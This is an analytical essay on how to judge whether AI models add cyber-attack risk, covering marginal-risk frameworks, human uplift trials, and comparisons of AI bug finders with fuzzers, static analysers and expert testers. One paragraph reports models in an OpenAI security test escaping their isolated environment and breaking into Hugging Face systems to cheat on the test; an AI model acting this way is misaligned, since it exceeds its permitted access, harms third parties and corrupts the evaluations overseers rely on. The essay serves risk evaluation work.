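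Carlini and colleagues make a similar point. They agree that Mythos Preview builds exploits from well-understood techniques, but they don't find this reassuring, because most human attackers reuse known techniques too. Turning a published fix into a working exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. In one of the harder cases, Mythos Preview did it in under a day for under $2,000. At $1,500 a day, that would pay for little more than one day of the researcher's time. A government that already employs such researchers saves some money, but a criminal group that could never have recruited one gains far more, and it can repeat the process for every new fix.

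Obscure software is also more exposed. Ptacek writes in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that many important components "have never even seen a fuzzer". They were fairly safe because skilled attackers had more worthwhile targets, but Ptacek thinks skilled attention now costs almost nothing.

Supporters of the view that AI makes existing methods cheaper and faster can accept all of this and reply that cheaper versions of known attacks call for different measures from a new kind of attack. Existing defences might not work at all against a new kind of attack, and defenders would first have to understand it. Against cheaper versions of known attacks, defenders need to apply existing defences more quickly and more widely. Most of Carlini and colleagues' recommendations are of this kind, such as shipping security updates faster, installing them automatically, and using available models to find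 flaws before attackers do.

Mozilla's logs offer some direct evidence for the reply. Human researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times with variations on one technique, so Mozilla changed the browser's design to block the technique in general. When it later read the logs of its AI searches, it saw many attempts at the same kind of escape, and the new design had stopped them, presumably because the AI models were attacking in the way people do.

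Changes to hardware could go further. Adam Finney of the CHERI Alliance, which promotes processors that enforce memory limits themselves, argues that such designs remove entire classes of vulnerability. They would do so no matter how easy it became to search for flaws. But replacing the world's processors would take many years, and Finney points out that defenders have to fix every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one.

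The reply therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up with the volume, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that the measures they list will be enough in the long run. Mozilla could assign more than 100 people to its bugs, but if The Build is right about PostgreSQL's add-ons, pgcrypto has no developer who regularly tries to break it.

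## The view that added risk matters more than novelty

It makes little difference to someone running a PostgreSQL server whether an attacker found the pgcrypto flaw through a new kind of ability or through ordinary code review at a very low price. People who hold the third view therefore want evaluators to measure how much more harm a particular actor could do with the model. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, treats any "additional or novel misuse risk" from a model as marginal risk, which includes risk from more of an existing ability as well as from a new one. It asks developers to consider whether a model would help an actor cause harm on a larger scale, more often, more cheaply or more effectively.

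In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea to cyberattacks. They argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for attack stages that used to require a lot of it. They would measure a model by how far it lowers those requirements compared with people and non-AI tools.

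### Six steps for open models

Much of this thinking comes from a debate about open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back or see how people use them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that this alone doesn't show how much danger a release adds, because attackers already have search engines, closed models and older software. They adapted a method from computer security, in which an analyst works through six steps:

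1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that those studies aren't necessarily wrong, but don't by themselves show an increase in risk. In its summary of the work, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls one MIT study a "cautionary tale" about leaving out the comparison with closed models or web search.

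One of Kapoor and colleagues' two worked examples is the automatic detection of software flaws. Attackers had long used fuzzers for this, but defenders had the same tools, along with layered protections and rewards for people who report bugs. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, so they judged the added risk low. Their judgment, made in early 2024, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic arguably tried to preserve defenders' better access by giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but the assumption about the balance looks much less safe now.

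The other example is fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make these by hand in Photoshop for decades, so the harm clearly wasn't new. Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable added risk, more than in their first example, because open models let people without editing skills make such images of specific individuals and there was no easy defence that they could see.

NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, used the same approach in its July 2024 report on open models. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technologies, and from open models already in circulation. It also pointed out that researchers mostly study models after their release, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may come too late to restrict it.

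### Measuring what a person gains

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful capability uplift, which they define as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with an advanced model beyond what conventional tools already allow. They want each experiment to include at least three conditions: people working without AI but with web search and other ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI.

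The main result is a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone).

Suppose people score 20 on a task, the AI scores 60 by itself, and people with the AI score 63. Then U is 63 ÷ 20, or 3.15. But the combined score is only 1.05 times the AI's own, so the people contributed very little, and less skilled users might have done about as well. An evaluator who hadn't tested the AI alone couldn't tell how little the people contributed.

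They consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so they recommend samples large enough to give at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Because a small study can easily miss a real effect, researchers who find no significant difference should test whether the effect falls within limits they set in advance. Researchers should also decide beforehand how much training participants get with the model and what scaffold it runs in, and register the whole plan with a government AI institute that can keep sensitive details private.

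Participants can't practise real attacks, so the tasks have to be safe substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks before they draw conclusions about dangerous ones. This is probably the hardest part of the proposal, because nobody can test whether the substitute predicts performance on the dangerous task itself.

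Few existing studies come close to this standard. Of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four don't give a sample size and only one released its data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful design at Amazon, which defined non-experts in advance and gave the control group a search engine. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

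Large human studies also take months, while new models appear far more often. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how the two were related in earlier models, and reserving human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This could work well when models improve steadily. It would be least reliable for a model that could do something its predecessors couldn't, the case that most worries people who believe in AI-only findings.

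### The distance between an actor and a harm

CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder to explain why one model can have very different effects on different people. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. Each actor starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or access. AI can add some of the missing rungs, and the outcome becomes feasible only when the ladder reaches the gate.

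Suppose an attack has three steps, all of which must succeed: reaching a target, writing an exploit, and using the access. A new model raises anyone's chance of writing the exploit to 95% and changes nothing else.

| Actor | Reach target | Write exploit, before | Use access | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0.001% | 0.095% |
| Criminal group | 90% | 5% | 80% | 3.6% | 68.4% |
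| State agency | 95% | 90% | 95% | 81.2% | 85.7% |

The model is decisive for the criminal group and barely matters to the state agency, while the novice would still almost certainly fail with it. A test of exploit writing alone would give the same score in all three cases. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly notes that a criminal organisation and a government might use automated searches for software flaws in different ways and so need separate threat profiles.

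The example also shows a weakness of the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer. The novice's chance of success rises 95-fold and the criminal group's 19-fold, but the novice's rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point and the group's by almost 65 points. Ratios make different kinds of task easier to compare, but they can make a tiny risk look like the most serious one.

But there may be many more novices than criminal groups. If a thousand novices each tried once, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.01 to about one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) account for this by separately estimating the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these without AI and then ask experts how a model of a given ability would change them.

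*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies this method, finds that the AI of late 2025 added risk in nearly all of the modelled attacks. It finds no clear link between an attacker's skill and the size of the increase, though one might expect the least skilled attackers to gain the most. These findings are based on estimates rather than observed attacks, and some of the estimates came from language models standing in for experts. In one scenario, an attack on large infrastructure, the models' rationales repeatedly included the claim that AI couldn't yet help much with sophisticated exploits, four months before Mythos Preview's exploit results.

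### When there is no baseline

The main objection to this view is that a wholly new kind of attack has no baseline for comparison. If nobody could carry out the attack before, everyone in the control group scores zero, and calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. There may also be no control group to recruit. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No human attacker chose that target, so asking what the attacker could have done without the model makes little sense. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no baseline in the usual sense.

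Vaccaro and colleagues reply that a zero baseline is informative. They treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, because the model has enabled someone to do harm who couldn't before. A simple difference also remains defined, since subtracting zero changes nothing. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) mention a parallel in biosecurity. One more laboratory working on a virus that several others already study may add little risk, whereas work on a novel pathogen adds new risks that people are less likely to accept. Comparing with a baseline rightly makes the novel case look worse.

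However, the flag is only as good as the trial behind it. Suppose 5% of people would complete a task with or without a certain model. In a trial with ten people per group, the chance that nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody with the model does is

0.95^10 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24.

About a quarter of such trials would flag a model that made no difference. With a hundred people per group, fewer than 1% would.

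A harder version of the objection concerns attacks that nobody thought to test. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't cover "unknown unknowns". Rodriguez and colleagues base their evaluation on seven types of attack, drawn largely from real incidents, and compare this to the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation. New products are hard to include in inflation statistics because they have no earlier price, and unfamiliar attacks are similarly hard to assess with a basket of familiar ones. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their basket, but they can add a new attack only after somebody has imagined or suffered it.

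Murray and colleagues try to reduce this problem by deliberately including some novel scenarios and breaking each into steps that experts can estimate. Many steps of a new attack will already have a track record. As a check, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert and gives little evidence of how well anyone can estimate a step that has never happened. In their own example of a novel risk, attacks become so frequent and widespread that they overwhelm defences that used to be good enough, so the new danger comes from more of an old ability.

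Another option is to estimate the total risk without comparing it to a baseline. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, like the US aviation standard of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Such limits would also catch small increases that add up, a danger that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) associates with shifting baselines. But Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. A wholly new kind of attack has no history like aviation's long record of flights and failures, so the objection also applies to estimates of total risk.

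### Four questions of fact

Measuring added risk doesn't avoid the dispute about novelty, because evaluators have to build the baseline from what others could have done without the model. All three views therefore depend on the answers to four questions:

- **Would fuzzing or static analysis have found the same flaws?** If they would have at a reasonable cost, attackers who could run those tools gained mainly time and money.
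- **Would skilled people with good tools have found them?** If so, the added risk comes mostly from actors who couldn't have hired such people.
- **Would earlier AI models have found them?** If so, the newest model adds less than its results suggest, although *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers are inconsistent about specifying whether their baselines include such models.
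- **Does the evidence from biology point the same way?** Physical obstacles matter more there, so the answer may differ from the one for software.

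## Whether fuzzing or static analysis would have found the same flaws

Google runs a fuzzer and an AI system side by side on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the results are the most direct evidence on this question. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the two for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, generates JavaScript programs to test engines like V8. The AI system, Big Sleep, is a language-model agent that reviews new code changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

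Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, and Big Sleep, an AI system, both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli usually starts on a change within a few hours, and Big Sleep runs once a day. They therefore get the same code at almost the same time, which avoids the doubt about how well anyone had fuzzed the OpenBSD and FFmpeg code that contained decades-old flaws.

### Three counts of the same six months

Groß counted the reports that each system filed from April to September 2026, then removed the less relevant ones in two steps.

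| What was counted | Big Sleep (AI) | Fuzzilli (fuzzer) |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep leads by 40% in the first row, Fuzzilli's count is nearly twice Big Sleep's in the second, and Big Sleep leads narrowly in the third. Because the leader changes with each row, neither of the large leads in the first two rows is enough to pick a winner.

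Big Sleep's count fell sharply at the first step because many of its early reports concerned V8's configuration or how its parts fit together. These bugs were real but had little effect on security.

Most of Fuzzilli's reports dropped out at the second step, apparently in large part because they were duplicates. ClusterFuzz, the Google system that files the reports, identifies duplicates by comparing crash details, so it can count one flaw twice if the program crashes in slightly different ways. Groß describes a report that ClusterFuzz filed and closed on the same day without developer involvement, most likely because the fix for another report had removed the same flaw. The last row therefore leaves out any report that developers marked as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, or never fixed. About 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports passed this filter, compared with 47% of Big Sleep's.

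Groß calls the final result, 45 to 37, roughly a tie. If each flaw were equally likely to come from either system, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 44% of the time.

Removing duplicates also hides some of the overlap between the two systems' findings. If both report the same flaw and developers mark the second report as a duplicate, only the first system gets credit, so the final counts partly depend on which system was quicker. The counts also don't show which system was cheaper, and Groß makes no cost comparison, because Google hasn't tuned either system to find the most bugs per dollar.

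### How much the two systems overlap

According to Groß, the bug tracker shows a 25% overlap between the specific bugs the two systems reported, but this method tends to underestimate the true overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix bugs quickly. If both systems could find the same 100 flaws, but developers fixed 75 of them before the slower system reached them, the tracker would show a 25% overlap instead of 100%.

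Project Zero ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that roughly 60% were flaws both methods could find in principle. This figure could be too high, because fixes to V8 are public and a model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training.

Suppose these percentages are the share of all distinct flaws that both methods find, and that each method alone finds half of the rest. Out of 200 flaws with a 60% overlap, both methods find 120 and each finds another 40 alone, so the fuzzer would have found 75% of the 160 flaws the AI found. With a 25% overlap, both find 50 and each finds another 75 alone, so the fuzzer would have found only 40% of the AI's 125. On these assumptions, the AI would also have missed between 25% and 60% of what the fuzzer found. Groß concludes that, under either estimate, a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one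 of the methods, and recommends using both.

V8 is close to a best case for fuzzing. Fuzzilli is a specialised tool that runs on many machines around the clock, and Groß is also its author (Fratric, 2021), so a poor set-up is unlikely to have limited its results. Most software has no comparable fuzzer, so fuzzing would probably find a smaller share of the flaws an AI finds there, at least until somebody spent time adapting a fuzzer.

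*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes a V8 flaw that fuzzers are likely to miss. One of V8's compilers stored a count in a field that was too small for the largest possible values. Big Sleep had already found the same mistake in a different V8 compiler. A fuzzer that starts from the test case for the old flaw makes small changes to it, so it stays near the code that the test case exercises. The new flaw was in another part of V8 and needed a completely different test. A static analyser's pattern for the old code wouldn't have matched the new code either, because the two compilers are written so differently. Park and Yun's AI system worked out the cause of the first flaw and looked for other places where the same mistake could happen.

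Park and Yun's system starts from past bugs, and it found 37 distinct new ones in V8 in about a month. However, their main experiments compare versions of the system with each other, not with rival fuzzers. They claim that fuzzers would rarely find some of these bugs, which is reasonable given how fuzzers work, but they didn't test it.

### Looking for a known flaw with a fuzzer

Big Sleep's makers ran a small test of this sort in 2024, after the system found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. The input that triggered the error was simple, so Google Project Zero (2024) looked into why fuzzers hadn't found it.

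Fuzzing missed the SQLite flaw partly for reasons unrelated to how subtle it was. The OSS-Fuzz harness for SQLite left out the extension that contained the flaw. Another harness included a version of the function from before the mistake was introduced. A third set-up could have reached the flaw, but few people seem to have used it.

The team then ran AFL, a popular general-purpose fuzzer, on the right version of the program, after checking that its starting examples contained the relevant keywords. AFL still hadn't found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. The team also added the keywords to AFL's dictionary, but concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an example very close to one that triggers it. AFL favours inputs that reach new code, which was a poor guide to finding this flaw.

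This was a useful check, but 150 hours is very little fuzzing. Hassler and colleagues estimate that electricity for fuzzing on their machines costs about 0.23 cents per core per hour, so at that rate the electricity for the whole attempt would have cost about 35 cents. Google's 2011 search of Adobe Flash used about 6,700 times as much computing. The result is also weak statistically, because if AFL needed 300 hours on average to find the flaw, a 150-hour run would still miss it about 61% of the time.

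Google Project Zero didn't claim that the flaw was impossible to find by fuzzing. The team pointed out that AFL is poorly suited to database commands because most of the commands it generates are invalid. It also thought that a fuzzer built for a particular target would probably be at least as good as Big Sleep at finding flaws. Two years later, with newer models available, Big Sleep was about as good as a fuzzer built for V8 at finding flaws in it.

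Google (2024) made the bolder claim that a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, "wouldn't have been discoverable with existing fuzz targets written by humans". A fuzz target is a harness for a particular piece of code. Google used language models to write new ones, which led to 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. The OpenSSL flaw was one of these and had probably been there for two decades.

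The claim is about existing targets, and people could have written new ones. In one project, AI-written targets raised the number of lines that fuzzing reached from 77 to 5,434, so the earlier targets had covered very little of that code. But reaching the code isn't always enough, as with the five million runs in FFmpeg. In cJSON, a library for a common data format, an AI-written target exposed a new flaw even though people had already written a target for the same function.

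### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers who build fuzzers have a poor record of comparing them. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, assessed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. Their own experiments showed that such problems can lead to wrong or misleading conclusions. Comparisons between fuzzers and AI deserve at least as much suspicion, because a fuzzer has less in common with an AI system than with another fuzzer.

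The fuzzer should be current. According to *BCFuzz Bytecode Driven Fuzzing for JavaScript Engines*, a newer fuzzer found 1.67 times as many bugs as Fuzzilli in 72 hours of testing on four JavaScript engines. If that advantage holds in everyday use on V8, Groß's comparison understates what fuzzing can do. But the figure comes from the new fuzzer's developers, and Klees and colleagues found problems in this kind of fuzzer comparison.

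How a fuzzer is set up matters as much as which fuzzer is chosen. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a tricky bug in a Rust library for matching patterns in text, which a commenter's general-purpose fuzzer had missed. A small fuzzer written specially for the library found that bug and another one. This is weak evidence, as matklad admits, because the fuzzer's author knew which bug to look for. The other bug is slightly better evidence, since nobody was looking for it. Hindsight can just as easily make a fuzzer look better than it is when someone runs it on an old version of a program to see whether it would have found a known flaw.

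It is also hard to compare a fuzzer and an AI at equal effort, because the effort needed to find each new flaw rises exponentially as fuzzing continues, as Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020).

Suppose a fuzzer's first flaw in a program costs $1, the second $2, the third $4 and so on, while an AI finds flaws for a flat $500 each. The fuzzer is cheaper for the first nine flaws, the last of which costs $256. The AI is cheaper from the tenth flaw on, which would cost the fuzzer $512, and the sixteenth would cost it $32,768. Someone comparing the two would therefore conclude that fuzzing is far better if they tested new code, or that the AI is far better if they tested heavily fuzzed code.

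An AI search presumably also gets more expensive as it goes on, but a new method still has bugs left that are easy for it to find. The fuzzer AFL once had this advantage. Google Project Zero notes that AFL was quite effective at finding bugs in SQLite in 2015 but seems to have reached a "natural saturation point" since then.

Fuzzers and AI systems both depend on luck, so a single run proves little. Following published guidance, including Klees and colleagues' paper, Hassler and colleagues gave each fuzzer ten 48-hour runs. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that versions of their AI system had found and gave the most thorough version five more tries at each, starting from the same past bug as the original run. It found 15 of the 21 at least once, but only 32 of the 105 tries succeeded. A single miss by an AI system is therefore weak evidence that only a fuzzer could find the flaw.

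### Bugs that don't cause a crash

Fuzzers usually have no bug oracle that can detect logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) reports a test of four ways to look for such bugs with a language model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers chose 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, most of them in SQLite and a library for image files. They gave the model the unfixed code and ran each method three times per bug.

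The researchers told the model what rule the code was supposed to follow in half of the trials, and the model had to work out the rule in the rest.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by the model | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution run by the model | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

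Symbolic execution is a form of static analysis that simulates a program's paths. The model found the 13 bugs in the last row by reading the code, so the symbolic execution tool contributed little to finding them.

A method succeeded if it submitted an input for which the old and fixed versions of the program gave different results. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the researchers scored them only after the run had ended. These rules probably explain much of why fuzzing scored zero. A fuzzer can run millions of inputs, but if a bug makes the program return a wrong answer without crashing, the fuzzer has no signal for choosing which inputs to submit.

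Giving the model the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs it found through code review. So for many of the bugs it had missed, the model could follow the code but had not inferred what the code was meant to do. Fuzzing found only one more bug with the same information, so not knowing the rule can't be the only reason it missed bugs. Someone still has to turn the written rule into an automatic check, and the fuzzer still has to generate an input that violates the rule.

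People can build oracles for some logic bugs. *Jit Picking Differential Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines* (2022) describes a fuzzer that checks a JavaScript engine's interpreter and compiler against each other. Both should produce the same result from the same program, so a difference reveals a bug. For algorithms, matklad similarly recommends writing a slow, simple version and comparing its answers with those of the fast one. These techniques work without AI, but only where someone can find or write a second version to compare with.

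Anthropic ran this test on its own model, and none of the four methods was a fuzzer that a specialist had set up for the program. The bugs were also of a type that was bound to be hard to find by fuzzing. And because the fixes were public, the model may have memorised some of them, which would help code review more than fuzzing. To check for this, the researchers asked the models about the bugs without showing them the code, but a model might recognise a flaw when shown the code even if it can't recall it unprompted. Memory of published fixes can't explain the results of a separate search that Pogorelec describes, in which the researchers found undisclosed bugs in macOS, part of Linux and the Rust compiler.

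### Proofs about libraries that fuzzers already test

Even with a perfect oracle, a fuzzer checks only the inputs it runs, and most programs have too many possible inputs to try. Formal verification avoids this limit by proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had "eluded detection for years". According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers were already testing them.

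The bugs are good evidence that fuzzing, as people practise it, misses real flaws. As with the FFmpeg flaw, they don't show that fuzzing with a better harness or more computing time would also have missed them. Unlike the proofs, a fuzzing run that finds nothing can't rule out that some untried input would cause a fault.

Experts could already formally verify software, but Anthropic notes that it took years of effort, which made it impractical for most projects. Someone who wrote 1,000 lines of proof a day would need about six years for an average library in this set and more than 700 years for all 180 million lines, although a person would probably write shorter proofs. A rich organisation could have paid to verify one library, but verifying all 123 looks much more like a result that only AI could have produced, because experts in this work are scarce.

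Fuzzing can also find flaws that a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. A runtime is the supporting code a program needs to run, and the proof relied on it being correct. Anthropic's proofs are about compiled code, so they should leave less unverified, but every proof relies on some assumptions about the system the code runs on.

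### Static analysis and its false alarms

Static analysers need no harness, and some of their rules catch flaws that never cause a crash. Hassler and colleagues compared five analysers with 13 fuzzers on 112 known vulnerabilities in seven open-source programs. The best fuzzer found 37 and the best analyser, CodeQL, found 31. Fuzzers alone found 33 of the flaws, analysers alone found 30, both found 10, and neither found the other 39.

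Fuzzers and static analysers together found 73 flaws, but only 10 of these (14%) were found by both. This overlap is lower than either estimate for Fuzzilli and Big Sleep, even though both kinds of tool are older than modern AI models. So when an AI finds many flaws that a fuzzer misses, the reason may only be that it works differently from a fuzzer, as static analysers do.

The five analysers together found 40 of the 112 flaws by an automatic count, in which an analyser got credit for reporting roughly the right type of problem in the faulty function. Two researchers then read all 424 reports in those functions and judged that only 35 described the actual flaw well enough for a code reviewer to identify it. By this standard, the analysers found only 12 of the flaws. Even if fuzzers also found all 12, the overlap between the two kinds of tool would be only 28%.

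The analysers produced about 44,000 reports. Each researcher spent roughly 20 hours on 424 of them, so one person reading them all at that pace would need about 2,100 hours, or a year of full-time work. Only 0.24% of CodeQL's reports matched one of the known flaws, though some of the rest may have pointed to real bugs that nobody had noticed. These numbers support Ptacek's complaint that the output of static analysers takes a lot of sorting.

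Hassler and colleagues switched on all the security-related checks and didn't tune the tools to each program. A specialist could have cut the number of reports a lot, or written a new rule for a particular mistake, but writing that rule would require knowing what mistake to look for.

AI models seem to be much more accurate than static analysers. Outside reviewers checked a set of Mythos Preview findings and judged about 90% of them valid. In functions known to contain a flaw, only 8% of the static analysers' reports described that flaw. The two figures measure different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

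Companies that sell AI tools sometimes claim more than anyone has tested. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, the company's scanner catches logic and access-control flaws that pattern-matching tools often miss. Hassler and colleagues' results make this plausible, but the page is marketing. SC Media reports Anthropic's view that traditional fuzzing could not have produced the steps needed to confirm the CGIF flaw, but this argument is weaker evidence than running a fuzzer and seeing it fail.

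Google and Anthropic ran most of the direct comparisons between their own AI systems and older tools. Google's comparisons are easier to trust because they include results unfavorable to its AI, such as the many V8 vulnerabilities that only the fuzzer found.

### When a model runs the fuzzer

Fuzzing now often uses AI, so the two can't always be compared as separate methods. In OpenSSL, a language model wrote the fuzz target and an ordinary fuzzer ran it. By then, Google's system could do four of the five steps in a developer's fuzzing work: draft a target, correct errors that stopped it from compiling, fix problems that appeared in a trial run, and sort the crashes from a longer run. People still had to do the fifth step, fixing the vulnerabilities.

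A model can also supply the rule that a fuzzer lacks. In property-based testing, as Anthropic explains it, a developer states a rule that a program should always satisfy, and a tool generates inputs to find a counterexample. For example, data should be unchanged after it is saved and loaded. A model could instead work out such rules from the code. Anthropic's logic-bug test suggests that this won't be enough for difficult bugs, since fuzzing found only one of the 21 bugs even with the rule supplied.

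DARPA, the US military's research agency, encouraged such combinations with its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and fix software flaws automatically. Competitors combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. One competitor, Team Atlanta, found a flaw in SQLite during the 2024 event. Google Project Zero says this is why it tested Big Sleep on SQLite.

Credit for what a combined system finds is hard to divide between its parts. Suppose a system that uses a language model and a fuzzer finds 50 flaws, but only 10 without the model and only 5 without the fuzzer. Removing the model loses 40 flaws and removing the fuzzer loses 45, so crediting each part with the flaws lost without it gives a total of 85, more than the system found. Most of the flaws take both parts to find, so no percentage describes how much of the work was AI.

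It makes more sense to ask whether people could have done the model's share of the work. People can write fuzz targets, although Hassler and colleagues point out that this often takes a lot of time and knowledge of the project. Existing methods could therefore probably find any single flaw that an AI-written target exposes. The case for calling the findings AI-only is stronger when a model writes targets for many projects at once. Google's models extended fuzzing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects, which people hadn't done in the eight years since OSS-Fuzz began.

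## Whether skilled people with good tools would have found them

Security researchers use fuzzers and static analysers, but they also decide where to look, read code, and follow up on odd results. A skilled person may therefore find a flaw that every tool misses. Yet only 12% of the papers surveyed in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) compare their AI security agent with people, while 36% compare it with non-AI tools.

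### What a fair human control needs

A tool-assisted human control has to match the AI system in several ways at once. Researchers need to state how skilled the people are and at what, because if experts on websites miss a flaw in a video decoder, that is little evidence that experts on video decoders would miss it too. The people also need the best non-AI tools and experience using them.

They also need the same target in the same condition, which takes some care. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a set of practice systems, and one model saved time and money by building on what another model had already done to the target.

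Whether an AI system outperforms skilled people can depend on whether both are given equal time or equal money. The system can run many copies of itself at once, so it may do far more than ten hours of work in ten hours. Whether it also outperforms people on an equal budget depends on how much the model costs to run.

Judges shouldn't know who produced each result. A judge who expects AI reports to be full of false alarms may dismiss a real flaw, and a judge impressed by AI may overrate a trivial flaw.

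### DARPA's team of expert hackers

The clearest precedent for such a control is DARPA's CHESS programme, which aimed to find and fix software flaws faster by combining human knowledge with automated systems. To learn whether the new systems were better than good hackers, DARPA included a control team of expert hackers called CHECKMATE, whose results were meant to be a "consistent baseline" for measuring the teams that built the systems. *Edge of the Art in Vulnerability Research Version 6* (Huiras, Ong and Ziegler, 2022) argues that a human baseline is the best and most convincing way to measure a technology meant to replace human expertise.

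They also call this baseline a "moving target", because people keep getting better tools. A control team using last year's methods would make the new systems look better than they were. CHECKMATE therefore surveyed new tools and techniques every six months while planning for the next evaluation. The sixth survey covers 13 tools, many for fuzzing, and describes one as too experimental for real programs. It also describes a study of how 16 expert reverse engineers work, because the team considered an analyst's approach at least as important as the tools.

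A baseline can't be both consistent and up to date. If an automated system beats the control team by the same margin two years in a row, the system may still have improved a lot, because the team has improved too. AI models have made this problem worse, because many of the best new tools are now AI models. A control team that used them would no longer provide a pre-AI baseline, but one that refused to would work less and less like actual experts.

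### Ten professionals and an AI agent on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) came closer than most studies to a proper control. The Stanford-led team had ten security professionals and several AI agents test the security of a university's real computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Seven of the ten professionals had previously found publicly listed flaws in other people's software. The researchers paid each professional $2,000, provided a student-level account and a computer with standard hacking tools, and asked for at least ten hours of work. The agents used the same kind of computer.

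The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version ran entirely on GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the technical skill it took. These are six of the 15 results:

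| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
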